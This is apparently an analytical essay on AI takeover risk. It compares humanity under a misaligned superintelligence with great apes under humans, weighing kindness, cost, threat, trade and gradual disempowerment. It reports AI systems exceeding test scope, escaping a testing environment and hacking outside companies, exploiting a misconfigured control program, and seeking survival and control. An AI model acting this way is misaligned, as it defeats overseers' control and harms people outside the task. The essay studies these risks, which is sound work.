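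Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could ever reach. The loss occurs because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. If the AI loses one ten-billionth of its reachable resources for each year it waits, it loses one part in 120 billion by waiting a month.

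In Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and has to decide whether to leave a gap for the Earth, which catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Leaving the gap would take some work. Collectors closer to the Sun would orbit faster than the Earth, so the gap would have to keep moving through the swarm to stay in line with the planet. The AI would also have to aim the collectors' waste heat away from the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares explain these difficulties in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but they agree that an AI that wanted to spare the Earth could probably do so with very little of its resources.

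### Why an AI might be slightly kind

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean wanting weaker beings that already exist to get what they want. Someone who is kind to cows in this sense cares what those particular cows would prefer, while someone who only enjoys looking at cows might replace them with prettier ones. Christiano thinks humanity would give more than a millionth of its resources to this kind of kindness. To be confident that an AI would give people less than a trillionth, one would have to expect it to be a million times less kind than humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has been able to check.

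Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents. As Christiano summarises the argument in a comment on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), human ancestors needed favours from their neighbours, couldn't track favours or kinship exactly, and used empathy to predict what others would do. Yudkowsky expects essentially no kindness from machine learning because it follows a different route.

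Christiano replies that a long list of causes makes kindness look less like a fluke. Suppose a mind's kindness is the sum of *n* independent influences, each adding *m* on average with a standard deviation of *s*. The total averages *nm* and has a standard deviation of *s*√*n*, so its spread relative to its average is (*s*/*m*)/√*n*. This relative spread is about a third as large with ten influences as with one, which makes a mind with almost no kindness much less likely. The calculation supports Christiano's argument only if similar influences also act on AI, which Yudkowsky denies. Christiano points out that developers train AI to imitate people and reward it for treating them well, or at least for appearing to.

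Christiano takes more seriously the objection that enough further training could remove an AI's kindness if kindness ever lowered its score. Evolution shaped human kindness while human ancestors were much less intelligent, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. Christiano thinks the AI would lose its kindness only if developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a real handicap.

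*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares the concern an AI would need to spare people with the reluctance people would probably feel to let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out, if one existed. Most people probably would want to save the octopuses, but apes are a harder test of human kindness because protecting them means giving up farmland and timber, which nobody has had to do for octopuses.

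### Why wealth is not enough

Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. The Sun has vastly more energy than the Earth's living things, but the AI could use both, and it would gain by doing so if the energy on Earth was worth more than the effort of collecting it. People would also be a threat, because a civilisation that had just built one superintelligence could build another. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill people than to monitor them all. A commenter disagreed, arguing that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body.

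Yudkowsky compares a superhuman AI's resources to the fortune of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. The Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault won't send $77 to everyone who would like it. He could easily spend that much on a cookie "if he wanted to", but his wanting the cookie would explain the purchase far better than his fortune would. This refutes the claim that people would be safe just because the solar system is large. Christiano agrees that the AI would need some reason to care but thinks it might well have one, so the argument doesn't refute him.

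An AI might also have modest wants and leave most of the sunlight alone. Yudkowsky doubts that developers would settle for such an AI. He argues that if one escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The computer o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a misconfigured control program and used it to launch a new copy of that computer, which printed the secret text o1 needed. The test shows persistence at an assigned task, not a desire for all the Sun's light. The point about developers is stronger, because companies do compete to build AI that gets more done.

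In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares says he would be glad to see a future full of strange minds enjoying themselves in ways he couldn't understand. But he thinks this wish is a human value. An ant queen, for example, won't hope that people get what they want, even if they hope that she does. He also thinks that giving an AI even a tiny concern for people that lasts as it grows more capable is almost as hard as fully aligning it.

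### Surviving by being useful

People might also hope to trade for their sunlight. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50 hours. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country ends up with the same food as before, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

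This calculation compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia takes Sylvania's land. Trade saves Freedonia only an hour, so Freedonia would gain more from conquest if the land was worth more than that after the costs of the war. Horses had useful work for thousands of years, but their numbers fell sharply once people had cars. Soares notes that horses remain largely because some people like them.

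*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of self-interest. In its model, a misaligned AI decides whether to trade with people or steal from them. An AI strong enough to trap people benefits from everything they produce later, so if it is patient, it takes only part of their output and even pays in advance for goods it could have stolen. This result is sensible as long as people make something the AI wants and can't get elsewhere with fewer resources, but it offers little comfort if machines can do all the same work with the same land and energy.

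### Keeping people but changing them

An AI that wanted to preserve people might still change them. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the human drive to protect nature is mixed with other preferences. People campaign for pandas but let the giant earwig die out with little notice. Many would alter the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living animals, so that it caused less pain. An AI with a similar drive might object to some human states of mind, such as loneliness, and breed people who never felt them.

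Slight concern for humans has the same problem. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* imagines an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of the many things "caring a little" could mean, not as predictions.

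Soares had used fish to make a similar argument to Christiano. He said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. Christiano answered that ordinary people would try something else if they found that the fish hated their help. This reply is convincing for help between people, who often ask those they are helping, but less so for apes. Zoos want their gorillas to be healthy, yet they have castrated young males because the breeding programme had too many.

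The exchange shifted Soares's view slightly, and he came to think there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and warp them to suit its preferences. Another commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* worried about that outcome more than about death. They argued that an AI that could pick up a trillionth of human kindness could also pick up a trillionth of the human enjoyment of power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways that conflicted with what they wanted.

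### Would an AI identify with its makers?

*Are We Their Chimps?*, a 2025 essay by someone who works on frontier AI, gives a different reason to expect an AI to care about people. The writer thinks a sufficiently capable AI with a broad knowledge of the world would see humans as its precursors and identify with them, much as people identify somewhat with chimpanzees. Memories shared with people would strengthen the bond, and the AI, wanting to preserve itself, would protect humanity too. The writer doesn't think this would happen without effort, but believes careful design could bring it about.

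The first commenter replied that chimpanzees "don't have a lot of rights". The writer pointed to Jane Goodall, who spent her life working on their behalf. But most people are not like Goodall, and another commenter observed that top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists. People care about many things more than chimpanzees, and readily trade away the animals' welfare, numbers and freedom for those things.

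The writer blamed limited attention, and a superintelligence's attention would be less limited. Greater attention would reduce harm done in ignorance, but it doesn't change what someone wants. The companies and officials who allowed building in the Tapanuli orangutan's forest knew about the species and went ahead because they wanted other things more.

Chimpanzees are also a poor example of precursors, because they are cousins of humans, not ancestors. The species humans descended from are all extinct, so nobody can observe how people would treat them.

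### Concern, value, cost and threat

These disagreements fit into one inequality. An AI spares people if

*w* × *V* > *C* + *T*

*V* is the value an AI would place on people's survival if it cared about nothing else, and *w* is the weight this AI actually gives their survival. *C* is the amount of resources that sparing people would take. *T* is the threat, or how much the AI expects to lose because living people might interfere with it.

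All the terms except *w* can be measured in galaxies. Suppose the AI can reach about 4 billion of them. An AI that cared only about people would give up all of them to keep people alive, so *V* is 4 billion. At Greenblatt's upper limit of a billionth, *C* is 4. Christiano thinks that a secure AI could easily keep the chance of serious trouble from people below one in a billion. If serious trouble meant losing every galaxy, *T* would also be at most about 4.

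Let slight concern mean a *w* of one in a million.

| Situation | *w* × *V* | *C* + *T* | Does the AI spare people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight concern, secure AI | 4,000 | 8 | Yes |
| Slight concern, AI that people might still defeat | 4,000 | About 40 million | No |
| Slight concern, secure AI almost as happy with digital copies | 4 | 8 | Only as copies |
| No concern, secure AI | 0 | 8 | No |

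In the second row, leaving people alive adds one percentage point to the AI's chance of losing everything. That is an expected loss of 40 million of its 4 billion galaxies, so the AI would spare people only if *w* were above 1%. In the third row, digital copies of people give the AI all but a thousandth of the value it would get from living ones, so keeping the living people is worth only 4 galaxies to it. The same calculation would apply if the AI edited people to suit its taste instead of copying them.

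If the AI has no concern for people, reducing what it gives up by sparing them doesn't help them. Even if *C* and *T* together amounted to a single star, the AI would still take the star. People would survive only if the right-hand side fell below zero, either because they were useful or because removing them would use more resources than it gained. Some apes survive for the second reason, in forest too steep or swampy to be worth planting.

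The result for slight concern also depends on what "slight" means. A *w* of one in a million works like a share of the AI's resources, so the amount the AI would give up for humanity grows with what it has. Its concern could instead have a fixed limit. An AI that would give up at most one star for humanity also cares slightly, but it would not give up four galaxies. Christiano's argument works only if the AI's concern is of the first kind, or if the AI values each additional galaxy less than the last.

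Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would fail to protect them from the AI's industrial expansion. That implies roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8). He adds that other civilisations might pay the AI to keep people alive. He still expects a takeover to kill about half of all people, with a 25% chance of extinction, partly because an AI might kill many people to win. One reader who found his reasoning sensible put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Nobody can measure *w* for an AI that doesn't exist, so the 85% and the 10–15% are both guesses.

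### What people have done for apes

Human concern for apes is small but clearly above zero. In the late 2010s, people spent a little under a millionth of world output on orangutans. An AI that gave people the same share of its resources would set aside around 3,000 galaxies for them, and in the table, a secure AI needs only 8 to spare them. Orangutans declined anyway because their forest was worth many times more to palm oil companies than people spent on protecting it. Their decline is therefore weak evidence that a secure AI with the same degree of concern would let people die, and better evidence of what happens when sparing someone requires giving up a lot.

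Apes may also have received more concern than people could expect from an AI. They look and behave like humans, so people's affection for them is much closer to what they feel for pandas than for earwigs. Even so, the concern has been selective. Mountain gorillas have daily guards and vets, while most western lowland gorillas live in unguarded areas. Someone can also care about the animals alive today and not mind if there are none later. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, for example, hated factory farming and wished chickens well, but said that a future without any chickens would be no loss.

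Much of people's concern for the apes also came late. Only about 250 mountain gorillas remained in the Virungas when their recovery began, and protection worked because some were still alive. Delay could be worse for people facing an AI. They would threaten it most during a takeover, before it was secure, and slight concern for them would have the least effect then. By the time the AI had enough resources and security to spare people easily, it might already have killed them.

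## Where humans facing AI differ from apes facing humans

People can influence what AI is like, prepare for it and bargain with it, none of which apes could do with humans. But people and apes need the same air, water and climate, and AI may need none of them. Several of these differences change what the apes' history implies for people.

### Choosing how AI is made

Gorillas had no influence on human evolution, whereas developers choose what an AI trains on, what behaviour they reward and whether to release the result. They can also test it in invented situations and delete it if it behaves badly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rests his case for building AI on this kind of control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it,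 rather than being fixed.

This improves people's prospects, but how much depends on whether developers get the AI they meant to make. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate of about one run in five is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the incident shows that a leading developer had not trained its model to stay reliably within its task.

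Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. In October, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, published an assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and only secondarily to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They judged the argument only from Anthropic's internal version of the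 report and did not run new tests on the models.

An AI that is safe mostly because it can't yet do much damage will become less safe as it becomes more capable. Orangutans high in the trees were safe from hunters for roughly the same reason until light spears spread. But apes had no way to change what hunters wanted, while developers have at least some ability to change an AI's goals.

### Seeing the problem in advance

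Gorillas could not have predicted the chainsaw, but people have been discussing superhuman machines since at least 1951, and many of those building them are now worried. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

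Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the letter and lists the number of signatures from each company. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by then, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz thinks the wording was about as strong as it could be without losing signatories, but Nate Soares, whom he quotes at length, thinks it was far too soft. Soares says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He also doubts that better security and oversight would contain a self-improving machine.

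Foresight may not help if each company is afraid to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if both cooperate. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each company scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1 instead of 3.

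A penalty of more than one point for racing would change both companies' best choice. If inspectors caught only half of the companies that secretly raced, the penalty would have to exceed two points. The signatories' request for technical tools matters because a treaty without any way to detect cheating would have to rely on enormous penalties or on trust.

The people who see the problem most clearly also have the most to gain from moving fast. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to an essay by Amodei, Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The owners of the Martabe mine were in a similar position when they took responsibility for protecting the orangutans around it. Foresight gives humans better prospects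 than the apes, provided that someone can make companies act on it when doing so costs them money.

### Talking and trading

In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) responds to the argument that a superhuman AI wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them, and that ants have plenty to offer. They could clean pipes, search buildings for smoke or repair small cracks. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so $5 worth of sugar might be enough to hire them. In a day they could carry off about 70 grams of scraps, roughly the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, and a human cleaner would probably charge more than $5 to do the same.

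Even very limited communication would help people trade with ants. If people could tell ants that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain. AI can already talk to people, so Grace thinks the main obstacle to trade with ants will not apply to trade between AI and people.

Apes are closer to ants than to people in their ability to bargain. A farmer can't offer chimpanzees a share of the maize in return for leaving the rest, and an orangutan can't promise to keep out of a garden. If they could, people would probably kill fewer apes in retaliation for crop raiding. But bargaining would do much less to save apes whose forest a company wanted for oil palm, because they would have nothing to offer worth as much as the land.

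People could face the same difficulty. Grace accepts that AI may eventually be able to do everything people can, which would make people less useful to AI than ants could be to people. She answers that this might happen long after AI becomes very powerful, and that even an unskilled creature can be useful by getting out of the way. But moving aside helps an AI only if killing people would take more effort, and people need somewhere to move to.

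An agreement also has to last. People could make a deal with an AI while they still control its computers, but they might have no way to enforce it once they lose that control. The ability to negotiate is therefore most valuable early on, and it helps people only while they have something to offer or can punish a broken promise.

### Bees, fungi and infants

Bees and people benefit each other without agreeing to anything. Bees pollinate crops and make honey, and beekeepers give them hives, treat their parasites and feed them when flowers are scarce. This relationship is much better for honeybees than most relationships with humans have been for apes. But beekeepers also decide where the hives go, replace queens and take much of the honey. Wild bees get far less help.

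Grace's example of leafcutter ants shows how far this kind of control can go. The ants grow a fungus underground, feed it leaves, and stop collecting any plant that turns out to poison it. They have kept the fungus alive for about 15 million years, which is a great success by the standard of survival. But in the more specialised ant species, the fungus grows swollen tips that the ants eat, and it no longer produces spores, so it depends on the ants to spread.

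AI currently depends on people, who run its power stations and build its chips. This dependence gives people a protection that apes never had, because no human economy relied on gorillas. The protection will weaken as robots and AI take over the work, just as bees might lose much of theirs if farmers had a cheaper way to pollinate their crops.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, compares humans and AI to a baby and its mother rather than to apes and humans. At a conference in Las Vegas reported by Fortune (2025), he said that intelligent AI would quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He proposed giving it something like maternal instincts instead of trying to dominate it. He considers a mother and baby the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. "If it's not going to parent me, it's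 going to replace me," he said, as Entrepreneur reports. Hinton has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but he regards more powerful AI as inevitable, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*.

Hinton's example of mothers and babies shows that greater intelligence doesn't always lead to neglect. However, human mothers care for their babies partly because natural selection favoured parents whose children survived, and AI has no such history. Hinton admits he doesn't know how to build the maternal instinct into AI. The instinct can fail even in apes, as when captive gorillas neglect their infants and keepers have to step in.

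A baby's control is also very limited. Its crying can get its mother out of bed, but she decides where it lives and what it eats, and she overrules it when she thinks its wishes are dangerous. Children grow up and make those decisions themselves, whereas humanity might always remain the infant. Hinton's proposal would give people a much kinder guardian than most apes have had, but it wouldn't solve Russell's problem of how humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy.

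### Human numbers, and the threat people pose

There are more than 8 billion people and probably fewer than a million great apes. People live on every continent except Antarctica, store food and know how to rebuild after disasters. A few days of rain may have killed 7% of Tapanuli orangutans, but no single storm could kill that share of humanity. If the human population halved every 16 years, roughly as Bornean orangutans did between 1999 and 2015, it would take about 365 years to fall to the number of mountain gorillas alive today.

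Large numbers help even against sudden harm. A disease that killed 95% of people, as Ebola did to the gorillas at Odzala-Kokoua, would leave about 400 million survivors, roughly the world's population in the late Middle Ages. But numbers protect humanity much better against extinction than against disempowerment, because those survivors would be in a terrible position to contest control of the future.

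Humans can also fight back, which could deter an AI from attacking them or give it a reason to kill them. As long as an attack would probably fail, the AI has good reason to cooperate. The danger is greatest when the AI could probably defeat people but still expects them to cause trouble if it leaves them alone. Apes never posed such a threat to humans, so their history is no guide to this stage.

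People could make the dangerous stage less likely by keeping enough control to stop an AI that attacked, and by offering it a safe alternative to fighting, such as a promise to store its data if they shut it down. The promise would have to be credible, and it would not satisfy an AI that wanted control of the future. Humans' large numbers improve their chances of survival, but it is unclear whether being a threat to AI also helps.

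### What AI needs from the Earth

Because humans and apes have similar bodies, people sometimes protect apes by protecting themselves. A government that keeps a river clean for its citizens also keeps it clean for the animals upstream. AI needs electricity, materials, cooling and space for its machines, but it doesn't need crops or a breathable atmosphere, and the oxygen in air even harms its machines by corroding metal.

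An AI would have no obvious use for human bodies and would share no infections with people. The remaining dangers are competition for land, energy and raw materials, and the risk that industry makes the planet uninhabitable as a side effect.

By a rough calculation, this could matter within six doublings of human power use. Power use would rise from about 20 terawatts to 1,280, or about 1% of the roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight the Earth absorbs. If the extra power came from nuclear plants, nearly all of it would end up as heat, adding about 2.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is close to the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Solar farms would add much less heat, but at an average output of 40 watts per square metre they would cover about a fifth of the world's land.

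An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that point in six years. Moving much of its industry into space could avoid the damage, but an AI that didn't care about people might have no reason to do so. Humans have a selfish reason to keep the planet habitable for large mammals and an AI might not, so this difference makes humans' prospects worse than those of the apes.

### Less time to respond

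Apes lived beside humans for a very long time before most of their modern losses, but they couldn't use that time to prepare. People can use it to write laws, test AI systems and train inspectors, so having less time would hurt people more than it would have hurt apes.

Humans may not have much time to prepare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR still judged the risk of catastrophe from those models to be low.

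Amodei's second essay proposes laws to slow the process in which each AI helps build a better one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and had delayed the main training of its own next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company would otherwise start using a new model to build its successor every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50–75%. The delay would be shorter if staff and older models kept working in the meantime. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

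One advantage of fast change is that people are more likely to notice it. Bossou's chimpanzees declined so slowly that for decades the group looked stable. By contrast, Axios reports that on 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The employees published their statement a week later. They were probably already preparing it when OpenAI disclosed the incident, but such incidents make it easier to persuade people that the problem is real. Overall, speed still makes humans' prospects worse, because it leaves less time to act on a warning.

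### Many AIs with many owners

Companies and governments own different AI systems, which may have different goals and compete with one another. Calling AI a second species is therefore misleading if that suggests a single group with common interests. People could use some AIs to monitor others, or find allies among them.

How much safety this adds depends on what one dangerous system can do. Suppose there are five powerful AIs, each with an independent 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe alone, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If any aligned AI could stop the others, all five would have to be misaligned, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But the risks are probably not independent, because companies use similar training methods and much of the same data, so a flaw in one system may well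 be present in the others.

It is unclear whether having many separate AIs would help humans, since apes also faced a divided species, with mixed results. Humans belong to rival countries, companies and armies, and some devote their lives to protecting apes. In the Virungas, apes benefited because even warring groups valued gorilla tourism. Elsewhere rivalry made things worse, as when districts in Borneo competed for plantation companies and armed groups in Congo fought over mines. AIs could bargain with one another without giving people a say, just as governments divide up forests without giving orangutans one.

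### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to do what people want, even if every AI follows its instructions.

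In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A company that replaces its staff with AI may do well, and competitors that refuse may go out of business. But if most companies do it, workers lose the wages that gave them influence as customers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the political effect to that of oil wealth. A government that gets its money from oil depends less on taxing its citizens and can more easily ignore them. Automated police and armies would also remove the soldiers and officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

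They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain wealthy but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. Suppose AI directs 1% of the economy, and that part grows by 30% a year while the part people direct grows by 3%. After about 20 years, AI would direct half of the economy, although people would be 80% richer than at the start. After 40 years, people would be more than three times as rich as at the start but would direct only about 1% of the economy. Someone looking only at human incomes would think things were going well throughout.

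Wealth might not protect people after that. AI-run companies could outbid them for land and energy, much as oil palm outbid conservation in Borneo. People have property rights, which apes lack, but those rights depend on courts and police that might no longer need public support. Governments could tax AI and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people dependent on the state just as it came to need them less.

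*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios like the one in *Gradual disempowerment* assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their power. This challenge is fair, since millions of unemployed voters could demand a halt long before they lost the ability to enforce one. But people would have to object while AI was still making many of them richer, and any country that slowed down would worry about rivals that didn't.

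Apes have no close equivalent to this process because human institutions never depended on them. Those institutions do depend on people, who still do the work, pay the taxes and staff the armies, and for now this is a major advantage. But people could lose this advantage, which apes never had, through thousands of separate decisions that each seemed sensible. Its long-run effect on human prospects is unclear.

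### Which way the differences point

The table compares people's prospects with those of apes under human control. Its judgements aren't equally important, and a single failure in how developers train AI could outweigh several advantages.

| Difference | Effect on people's prospects | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| People design and train AI | Better | Developers can't yet reliably get the goals they intend or confirm that they have |
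| People can foresee the problem | Better | Competition discourages companies and countries from acting on it |
| People can talk and trade | Better at first | Trade protects only those with something to offer and a way to enforce the deal |
| AI currently depends on people | Better at first | Automation will reduce the dependence |
| People are numerous and widespread | Better for survival | Survivors could still lose control permanently |
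| People can threaten AI | Unclear | The threat may deter an attack or provoke one |
| AI may not need a living biosphere | Worse | AI has no use for human bodies and could move its industry into space |
| AI may change within years | Worse | Sudden changes are easier to notice than slow ones |
| Many AIs have different owners | Unclear | They may share flaws, or make deals that leave people out |
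| Human institutions still need people | Better now, unclear later | People could lose influence gradually while growing richer |
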